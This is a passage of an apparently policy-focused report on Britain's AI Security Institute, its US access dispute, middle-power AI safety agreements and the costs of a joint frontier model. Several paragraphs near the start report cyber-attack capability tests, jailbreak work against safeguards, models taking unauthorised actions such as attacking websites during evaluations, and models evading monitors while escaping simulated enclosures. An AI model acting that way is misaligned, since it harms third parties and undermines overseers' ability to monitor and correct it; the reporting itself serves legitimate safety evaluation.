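AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023. It took the name AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" and announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). The new name signalled more attention to threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and less to questions such as bias.

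The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from frontier developers and leading universities. The government allocated it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* notes that this makes it the world's best-funded body of its kind. Britain can afford to test frontier models well, but not to build them. The institute's annual budget is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

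Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and no British law makes them submit a model before release. They have reason to take part because the institute's staff may find a dangerous flaw before criminals do, and a company can cite the tests when it defends its product. Anthropic did so on 12 June, when it listed AISI among the teams that had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

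For example, AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, and published the results as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The first set of tests was "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model had completed any of these before April 2025.

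Because a real attack involves more than breaking into one system, AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where the model has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview therefore averaged about 18 steps in its seven failed attempts, so its lead came largely from the three complete successes.

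Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no staff watching for intruders, no active defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. The results were strong evidence that the model could attack small, badly protected networks once someone had given it access and instructions.

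The institute also tests safeguards by trying to get round them. According to *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal* (Holly, 2026), it made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" for Fable, a technique that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Anthropic stated on 12 June that nobody had found one. These statements are compatible and suggest that the safeguards were strong but might not hold for long against skilled people. In August AISI announced that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code.

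AISI does some of this work with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together after the June export order, so the dispute had not ended their cooperation. Moonshot usually publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so AISI can test them without anyone's permission.

AISI's latest research depends more on developers' help. One way to supervise a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI found that newer models solve more hard problems without writing any reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older models did.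 AISI concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading the reasoning. Researchers with only a paid subscription would struggle to do this kind of study, because Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full reasoning.

### The dispute over unreleased models

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations, which excluded AISI. The Financial Times reported that this alarmed officials in London, who feared the institute would lose access to the most advanced models. Some suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of the report by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika.

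The government played down the problem. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The European Union was further behind. Its cybersecurity agency had only just begun testing Mythos 5, after months of talks, and had no access to version 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

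Later that month Politico reported that the suspicion was correct. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. An American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before American partners got the models, and said this was its policy for every new frontier model. An official had given Axios much the same reason for the export order in June.

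Formally, the request was only for a delay, but the value of testing before release depends on timing. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to give the US government up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with trusted partners. If a company then released the model as soon as the US government had finished, AISI would have no time to find a flaw before the public could exploit it. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra shows either that both governments sometimes had time to test a model before release, or that officials did not apply the policy as consistently as they claimed.

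The news came in the same week that Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, argued at the United Nations that AISI should play a leading part in international AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Less than three weeks later, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that his administration had reversed its request. Sharing unreleased models with AISI is still voluntary, but according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers can again do so without displeasing the White House.

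### AISI as a bargaining asset

Many people in British politics regard AISI as one of the country's strongest assets. Startup Coalition's *Trump's Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs* points out that sceptics dismissed the institute at first and that the United States then copied it. AISI's reports give ministers information about frontier models that few other governments have. American developers and the US government also benefit from having a second team of skilled testers, since different teams find different flaws. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence that every country would need in a shared crisis.

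That is a good argument for American restraint, but the US showed none in June. Holly calls AISI a "sobering example" for anyone who hopes to win favour in Washington, because the institute helped to test Fable and Britain lost access to the model anyway. In September American officials made only a request, with no legal order, and Anthropic appears to have followed it.

The October reversal is the best evidence on the other side. British officials had worked closely with Washington on the problem, and AISI's reputation may have helped them. But the report of the reversal gives no reason for it, and American companies that value AISI's tests may have pressed for it too. The same administration had also imposed and then lifted the export controls within three weeks, so the reversal may not last.

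Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government in the House of Lords after the June order, said Britain should develop "technologies that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. The US could do without AISI, because CAISI tests the same companies' models and has had Anthropic's promise of earlier access and more help since June. If Britain threatened to stop sharing its findings, the Americans would lose a useful second opinion, while AISI could lose the early access that keeps its staff's knowledge up to date.

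## What middle powers have proposed and agreed so far

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the best-known case for cooperation between middle powers at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. *Tech sovereignty and the UK in the world today*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, quotes him on a "rupture in the world order" and on great powers that use economic ties to coerce other countries. He warned that countries not at the table would be on the menu. He wanted democracies to work together on AI so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". AI was only a small part of the speech, and Carney did not propose building a model.

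Proposals from governments and think tanks differ widely in what they require of members. A shared position on safety requires little more than signing a statement. Shared testing and incident reporting require skilled staff and some exchange of sensitive information. For shared procurement, standards and applications, governments commit part of their spending to common products or to each other's suppliers. To develop models together, members have to provide money, chips and researchers for years and agree on who controls the models. By December 2026, middle powers had signed several agreements on safety and testing but had done little on procurement, and no government appeared to have paid for a joint frontier model.

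### Shared positions on safety

The broadest agreement is a joint statement that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes three demands. Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models pass certain capability levels. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

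The president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed at the launch. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

The statement committed its signatories to very little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding and does not define the capability thresholds. It asks UN members only to explore a new body, whereas the IAEA has inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the United States could hold developers liable now by enforcing existing laws. Enforcing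 those laws would be quicker, but it would give countries such as Kenya and Singapore no say.

Britain did not sign, and neither did the United States, China or France at the launch. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain "noticeably absent" in October, and the government does not appear to have given a reason. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, offered one when he urged Burnham to sign. He wrote that the government wants to stay in step with Washington partly because Britain has special access to American models through AISI, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Burnham, who was about to meet Donald Trump for the first time, said he wanted to act as an "honest broker" and to assure Trump that Britain was looking for a balance between stifling AI and releasing it without safeguards.

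Jones's explanation fits an earlier decision. In February 2025 Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China and India supported. Downing Street said it could not agree to every part of the text and would sign only what was in the national interest, according to Rediff's *US, UK refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But if Britain stayed out in September to protect AISI's access, the White House's request to developers that month suggests that Britain gained little at first. France's absence also shows that a country could have reasons other than closeness to Washington for not signing.

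British ministers have argued for international rules all the same. In July, as foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper warned against waiting for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima" before the major powers agreed on principles, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). Burnham wants the agreement to come through the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. His proposed "Manchester Compact" has four parts, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

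- People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Much of this overlaps with the Norwegian and Finnish text, though Burnham's list omits mandatory testing before release and a new international institution. The membership would also differ. The G20 includes the United States and China, but only five of the 20 countries behind the September statement belong to it (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye), and neither Norway nor Finland is a member.

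The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block or weaken the compact. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The leaders' summit in Manchester is not until 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until then to act. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI told him in November that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

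### Shared testing and incident reporting

On 9 November 2026 Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, organised by French president Emmanuel Macron. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). The signatories promised to create a common framework for assessing and managing risks, accept responsibility for the systems they build or use, and share information and early warnings about serious incidents.

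A public register would hold risk assessments in a standard format so outsiders could compare models. The companies also agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. All of this is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

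Britain took part in the talks but did not sign the declaration. The French presidency listed the UK and Japan among the eight countries whose leaders joined Macron's video call, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, but neither is on its list of signatories. (Global News counts Japan as an endorser, but the list published by the Canadian prime minister's office leaves it out.) Downing Street's summary, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), records that Burnham offered AISI's expertise and does not mention signing. The declaration is still open to new members. The government did not mention it when announcing the Manchester Compact three weeks later. One British company, Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video presenters, did sign.

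It seems Britain would have given up little in practice by signing, since AISI already tests more models than most of the signatories could. Countries that want their own evidence about frontier models have to pay for a body like it. AISI's £66 million a year is well above the $10 million its American counterpart gets, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Burnham has offered AISI's capabilities to other countries, which could spare them much of that expense. But the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, so developers would probably have to consent before it could share details of an unreleased model.

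Britain's October Budget also added more than three times as much money for AI testing and security as for the Sovereign AI fund. According to 10 Downing Street, it provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, compared with another £140 million for the fund.

Britain's closest testing arrangement with another middle power is with Canada. The two governments began a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it in October 2026. Under the renewed agreement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), they will develop compatible security standards and share more information. Sensitive reports will go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Experts from both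 countries will regularly discuss new capabilities, risks and testing methods. The governments promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Britain does not yet have a law that makes companies report serious AI incidents, so it can share only those that companies choose to disclose or that its own agencies discover. In October Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would consider such a law, according to Chatham House.

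### Shared procurement, standards and applications

Some proposals would leave building frontier models to others and concentrate on using them well. In RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern argue that building the most advanced model is "neither realistic or necessary" for Britain or Canada. They think a model near the frontier is good enough for most purposes, from shipbuilding to healthcare, if organisations integrate it properly into their work.

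A proposed UK–Canada Partnership on AI Deployment would have five parts. A jointly funded accelerator would back defence products that are nearly ready for use, including risky or hardware-heavy ones that venture investors avoid. The governments would buy some systems together and recognise each other's standards, which would lower prices and give start-ups a larger market. The two countries' institutes would test products jointly, and their armed forces would try out military AI in joint exercises. A visa and exchange scheme would let specialists work in either country. Allies in Europe and Asia could join later.

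The October agreement between the two governments covers some of the testing and standards work and might lead to staff exchanges. It does not include joint procurement, the accelerator or the military trials, which would cost the most.

Brookings set out a more ambitious plan in September 2026. It would bring together Japan, South Korea and Europe, with countries such as Britain, Canada and India joining over time. It focuses on physical and industrial AI for robots, power grids, hospitals, railways and factories. American companies are less dominant there than in general-purpose models, and buyers may reject Chinese equipment on security grounds, however cheap it is. Brookings also notes that anyone can get a near-frontier Chinese open-weight model at very low cost, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

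The plan depends on binding procurement commitments. Each government would commit a fixed share of its purchases in certain categories for a set number of years and let suppliers from the other members compete for those contracts. A company with a guaranteed contract can borrow against it to pay for development, as Airbus could with its first aircraft orders. The contract also gives the company the data from real use that it needs to improve robots and industrial systems.

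Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. Committing 0.5% of that for one year would direct €10 billion to the coalition's products, as much as the EU and its members plan to spend on their largest AI computing centres. Governments would spend most of this money anyway, so they would need less new taxation or borrowing. But hospitals and railways may have to accept a product that is more expensive or worse than a foreign one. World Trade Organization rules also limit discrimination between foreign suppliers, with exceptions for security.

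Procurement alone would not pay for the plan. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but says the most plausible European and national sources can provide only tens of billions. It suggests starting with a single project built around Japan's Noetra, which expects to have a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030. It cites the European cloud project Gaia-X as a warning. Gaia-X had a standards association but little capital and no product that a single organisation was responsible for, and after years of work it had not produced a rival to the large American cloud providers.

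British advocates have proposed smaller schemes. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends that NATO members agree on compatible cloud systems so they can pool demand and avoid depending on a single supplier. It also suggests that the Sovereign AI fund back open-source developers in Europe and the Commonwealth. The fund has so far invested in companies it regards as British.

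### Britain's agreements with individual countries

The clearest official account of what Britain wants from other middle powers is *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), a speech that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, gave at RUSI on 28 April. She argued that AI sovereignty meant reducing excessive dependence and gaining leverage, and that Britain should not try to "go it alone". She wanted Britain to become an "indispensable partner" by supporting more British AI companies and working more closely with like-minded countries.

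She proposed two kinds of joint work. One was investment in parts of the AI industry where Britain and its partners have an advantage. Her model was the Quantum Development Group, through which 13 countries cooperate on quantum technology, including on investment. The other was resilience and AI security, for which she named France, Germany and Canada as partners, according to Reuters. Only the security work had a date. The international network of AI security institutes, which Britain chairs, was due in July to publish best practice on evaluating models.

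Kendall listed agreements with Germany, France, Canada and Japan. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes two military agreements that Burnham has added since then.

| Partner | Agreement | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | AI security partnership, renewed October 2026 | Security standards, information-sharing and evaluation |
| France | Entente Technologique, agreed 2025 | Technology in general |
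| Germany | Strategic Science and Technology Partnership | Science and technology, including a £6 million quantum project |
| Japan | Digital Partnership | AI, cyber security and data |
| Ukraine | AI agreement, August 2026 | Battlefield data for training military AI |
| United States | AI and autonomy partnership, September 2026 | Military AI and protection of critical infrastructure |

The agreement with Ukraine comes closest to joint development. Britain can train its specialised military systems on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in return Ukraine gets help from British researchers and companies. But that data would be of limited use for training a general-purpose model.

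None of the six is a commitment to build a frontier model. Britain's firmest commitments to other middle powers concern safety and security. It already has AISI and an established cyber security agency in these areas, and can offer more than it asks for. Kendall set out an ambition for joint investment in AI but announced no fund, partner or project. She also stressed that working with middle powers would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

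### Shared development of models

Shortly before India's AI summit in February 2026, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, proposed that middle powers pool the cost of developing frontier AI. Its paper *Capability club* argues that they need guaranteed access to frontier AI, and can get it either by depending on the United States or China or by building their own. The paper considers building safer but too expensive for any of them alone, so it proposes that the EU start a club with countries such as Britain, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea.

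Members would begin with joint research into new methods, including AI for robots, hoping for a breakthrough that would make frontier development cheaper. ECFR recognises that a new method would still need a lot of computing power, so the EU would let other members use its planned AI gigafactories, computing centres with up to 100,000 advanced chips each. In exchange, those members would help pay for the gigafactories and give Europeans access to their own computers. Britain would contribute the AI Research Resource, whose largest computer is equivalent to about 5,300 H100 chips. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips would have about 19 times that capacity even if its chips were no faster than H100s, so Britain would probably have to contribute mostly money or expertise.

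Within nine months of the summit, governments had signed two declarations on safety, while joint development was still a proposal. ECFR had expected the club to agree more easily on development than on regulation, because most middle powers were then more interested in innovation. Agreement on safety came first partly because alarm about AI's risks has grown, and partly because declarations require little of the governments that sign them.

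Macron made the most direct appeal for a joint frontier model. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he called on independent states that do not want to become "vassals" of either great power to build an open-source frontier model together, pooling their computing power and capacity to invest, according to Duma's *Макрон призова за алтернативен изкуствен интелект* (2026). GZERO Media reports that he invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states, among others.

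Making the model open would protect members if the project broke up, since each could keep using its own copy. But countries that had paid nothing could download it too, which would weaken the incentive to join. Macron's term is ending, and this was his last speech to the General Assembly as president, so a project that takes several years would depend on his successor. No other government appears to have pledged money to the project.

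Several existing programmes resemble a funded project to build a joint frontier model but fall short of one. On 30 July 2026, the EU opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion in public funding, about half from the EU and the rest from national governments. According to Brookings, the first should start operating around mid-2028. The money will buy shared computing power that companies and researchers can use for many purposes, but it does not commit anyone to train a particular model.

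France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 to look for breakthroughs in AI, with support from 30 leading researchers. ECFR describes it as a way to attract public and private funding. That is not a budget for a training run, but the initiative might become the start of a joint laboratory.

The EU funds OpenEuroLLM, a joint language model that universities, companies and computing centres in several countries are developing. Its budget is about €37 million ($43 million). Renting the chips for one training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly four to eight times as much, not counting staff, data or experiments. OpenEuroLLM shows that European institutions can organise a shared model, but at a scale far below the frontier.

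The Paris summit declaration that Britain refused to sign in 2025, which the Canadian Prime Minister's Office published as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), announced a shared platform to support AI in the public interest. The platform is meant to help many projects with data, computing power, model development and other needs, and to reduce duplication among them. The platform's stated aims do not include building a frontier model.

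Governments have put larger sums into companies and consortia at home. Japan supports Noetra, South Korea runs a competition between domestic groups of developers, and Britain has Sovereign AI. Brookings blames this kind of nationalism for much of Europe's trouble, because member states compete over where the computers will go, whose company will lead and who will get the jobs. A joint project would have to settle these questions before it started. The policy analyst Anton Leicht has proposed ways to do so, as have Abecassis and colleagues.

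Canada has gone further than most both in supporting international cooperation on AI and in investing at home. It signed the September statement and the Paris Call, renewed its partnership with Britain and has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it. But the 1.6 billion Canadian dollar investment in AI models that Carney announced in the autumn went to Cohere, a Canadian company.

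## What a joint frontier model project would cost and how it would be organised

The two most detailed plans for a joint frontier project give very different costs. The November 2025 Oxford memo by Abecassis and colleagues projects that in 2028 the world's leading AI cluster (a group of chips linked to work together) will cost $20.6 billion and the leading training run $6.6 billion. Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years. His figure covers an entire laboratory, including its staff and the payments needed to keep voters' support, rather than one cluster and one training run.

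### The Oxford memo's plan

Under the memo's plan, member countries would pool computing power, researchers and data. They could contribute in money or in kind, for example by lending a data centre, and would receive rights to use the results. The research would take place at a few core sites rather than in every member country, because a laboratory needs many leading researchers in one place.

The chips could be more spread out, because developers can train one model across several data centres, though according to the memo concentrated chips will probably keep some advantage. The French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on a related technique called federated learning. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the memo, explains that each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model,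 so sensitive data never leaves the country.

Much of the computing power would come from machines that Europe is already building or planning. According to the memo's chart, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, less than 5% of what OpenAI was using two months later. The true total was higher, because the chart includes only clusters that researchers could identify. Under the memo's forecast, five EU gigafactories would add more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. But The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that construction of the first sites will begin only in 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion was firmly committed when bidding opened in July 2026.

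Europe's existing supercomputers have other users, and so far governments have pooled only a little of their capacity. aicentral's *Sovereign Compute* reports that in June 2026 the European Commission awarded a consortium called EUROPA up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for one year. The consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, must build an open model with 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. The award may be the largest allocation of computing time to a European AI project. A frontier project would need a much bigger share, which universities and companies would have to give up.

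The memo proposes funding many small, exploratory research projects and a few large training runs, without trying to match American spending. The work would concentrate on problems such as reasoning and reliability, where a better method may achieve more than extra chips. The memo cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. DeepSeek is a doubtful precedent for an independent project, since Chinese developers have gained a good deal from distilling American models.

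Germany is already making bets of this kind on a small scale. Its innovation agency, SPRIND, is spending €125 million over two years on teams trying new approaches to AI, according to Večernji list's *Europa više ne želi ovisiti o Americi*. Up to ten teams get up to €3 million each, the best then get up to €8 million, and at most three get up to €15.5 million each in a final round. Jano Costard, who runs the programme, says Europe can't compete with today's Anthropic and has to find methods that current systems lack. Some experts consulted by the EU's AI Office also recommended a few high-risk bets, although their candidates included the current approach, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*.

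Leicht thinks the project is unlikely to succeed by finding new methods, because a developer with more chips and researchers would probably find any better approach first. His argument is persuasive for ideas that need large experiments to test, but less so for ideas that the leading companies neglect because their present methods earn so much money. Even if the project found such a method first, the leaders could copy it quickly unless the project kept it secret.

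The memo projects the cost of training runs by starting from the $480 million cost of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and multiplying by 2.4 each year, the rate at which the cost of the largest runs grew between 2016 and 2024. For clusters, it starts from the $3 billion of hardware used for Grok 3 and multiplies by 1.9 each year.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.48 billion | $3.0 billion |
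| 2026 | $1.15 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.76 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.64 billion | $20.6 billion |

The arithmetic is correct, but the starting point for clusters is low. xAI's Colossus already contained $7 billion of hardware in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the study that supplied the memo's growth rate. Starting from $7 billion, the leading cluster would cost

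$7 billion × 1.9³ = $48 billion

in 2028. The cost of a run includes electricity and a share of the hardware but no salaries. Adding the two columns would count some of the hardware twice.

The other forecasts in the memo's notes vary widely. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, expects leading training runs to cost $1 billion to $10 billion by 2028, and clusters to cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

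### Leicht's $500 billion budget

Leicht wrote his essay just after the American order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026. He argues that if the US keeps tight control of the best models, middle powers can protect themselves only by owning a frontier model. He says readers can take his plan either as a proposal or as a demonstration that the idea is hopeless, and he doesn't expect governments to adopt it. He warns that his numbers may be far off but thinks the order of magnitude is right.

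| Item | Leicht's figure | What it works out to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips in data centres, using 5–6 GW | $275–300 billion | $92,000–100,000 per chip |
| Rented compute until those sites open | $25 billion | 20 months at $1.25 billion a month |
| Staff | $65 billion | The components add up to $62.5 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion | About half the sector |
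| Electricity | $3 billion | About 10 months at full load and US prices |
| Power generation and grid improvements | $10 billion | $1.7–2 billion per GW |
| Access to foreign AI agents for 18 months | $3 billion | About $2,500 per employee per working day |
| Payments to hold public support | $80 billion | About 16% of the total |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** | |

Owned computing power makes up more than half the cost. A chip from Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation, has roughly two and a half times the H100's peak speed. Three million of them would be about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, more than four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Leicht's price per chip includes a premium because the project would have little experience of building data centres and would be buying in a crowded market.

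He may be overestimating this part of the cost. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that rate continued and the project spread its purchases evenly over four years, the same money would buy about 55% more computing power than at first-year prices.

The rental budget would give the project a modest start. Leicht bases his price on the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays to rent computing power from xAI. According to Epoch AI, that deal covers about 300,000 H100-equivalents at one site and part of a second. OpenAI was probably using around 850,000 for research alone at the end of 2025, if research had the same share of its chips then as it had of its compute over the year. Leicht would also have the project take over its members' public supercomputers, but Isambard-AI would add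 only about 5,300 H100-equivalents.

The staff budget has three groups of employees. Seven founders would share $2.5 billion, or about $357 million each, which fits Leicht's statement that they would need guaranteed packages in the hundreds of millions. He then allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers on $5 million to $8 million a year. Over four years their pay comes to

150 × $5–8 million × 4 = $3.0–4.8 billion,

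so he has budgeted at least twice what they would cost. Spending the full $10 billion would mean paying each of them nearly $17 million a year.

Another 3,000 staff would cost $40 billion, an average of $3.3 million a year each, which is high for people below the senior tier. Leicht argues that a public project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. Cutting the average by $1 million a year would save $12 billion. He sets aside a further $10 billion to compensate recruits for shares they would forfeit by leaving their current employers. Correcting the error in the senior researchers' pay would reduce the staff bill to $55–57 billion, but would reduce the whole budget by less than 2%.

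The $25 billion for buying companies would pay for the useful parts of firms such as Mistral, Cohere and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Investors valued Mistral alone at $13.7 billion in early 2026, according to aicentral, so this budget is tight. Leicht would absorb the teams but drop the brands, because he thinks leading researchers believe these companies have failed to reach the frontier.

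Electricity is the budget item most clearly set too low. At the American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, sites drawing 5.5 GW would use $3.6 billion of electricity a year. If the sites opened at a steady pace over the four years, the total would be about $7 billion. If they were all in Britain and paid four times the American price, it would be about $29 billion.

The budget for AI agents looks adequate by this year's standards. It allows an average of $2,500 per employee per working day for inference, about four times what the median OpenAI researcher spent in August 2026, though less than the heaviest users spent. But American developers may refuse to sell their best agents to a competitor. Leicht expects the project to switch to its own agents once it has a strong enough model.

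The $80 billion for public support would fund cheaper electricity, payments to regions that host data centres and compensation for people harmed by AI. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes", but notes that some governments have been considering such measures anyway. Without this support, the total would be $406–431 billion.

His list of costs leaves out expert-labelled data and serving the model to users. He expects governments to go on subsidising the project after it produces a frontier model, because it would lack the American companies' customers.

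### Why the totals differ

The two plans agree much better about computing power than their headline figures suggest. Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, as Denain and Wu estimated. If the memo's $6.6 billion run were the same share of a laboratory's spending in 2028, the laboratory would spend

$6.6 billion ÷ 0.096 = $69 billion

on research compute that year. Leicht's $275–300 billion for chips and data centres is $69–75 billion a year. The match is partly luck, because the 9.6% comes from one company in one year, and chips that the project buys would keep working after the four years are up. But a reader who starts from the memo's own projection and adds the cost of experiments and failed runs arrives at the same scale as Leicht.

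Most of the remaining difference comes from costs that the memo leaves out. Leicht budgets $180 billion, more than a third of his total, for staff, company purchases, power projects and payments for public support.

The plans also treat inference differently. The memo leaves each country to pay for its own use of the model. Leicht says the project would need less inference than an American developer because it would have few customers at first, but he still gives it as many chips as one of those developers planned to have. American developers use a large part of their chips to serve customers, so the project might match their computing power for research with half as many chips. That would reduce its total cost to about $350–360 billion, but member governments would then need other chips to run the finished model.

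Abecassis and colleagues also disagree with Leicht about the value of a project that falls short of the frontier. They say the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because such a project would still train researchers, collect data and build useful infrastructure. Leicht sees little value in a national model that trails behind, so he wants governments to aim for the frontier or not start.

Leicht puts the cost at $125 billion a year. That is large but affordable for the members he thinks most likely to join, the EU, Canada and Australia, at roughly half a per cent of their combined economic output. He compares it with Germany's special debt packages. However, the €500 billion infrastructure fund that Germany created in 2025 is spread over 12 years and pays for things voters recognise, such as railways and schools.

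### How training costs are changing

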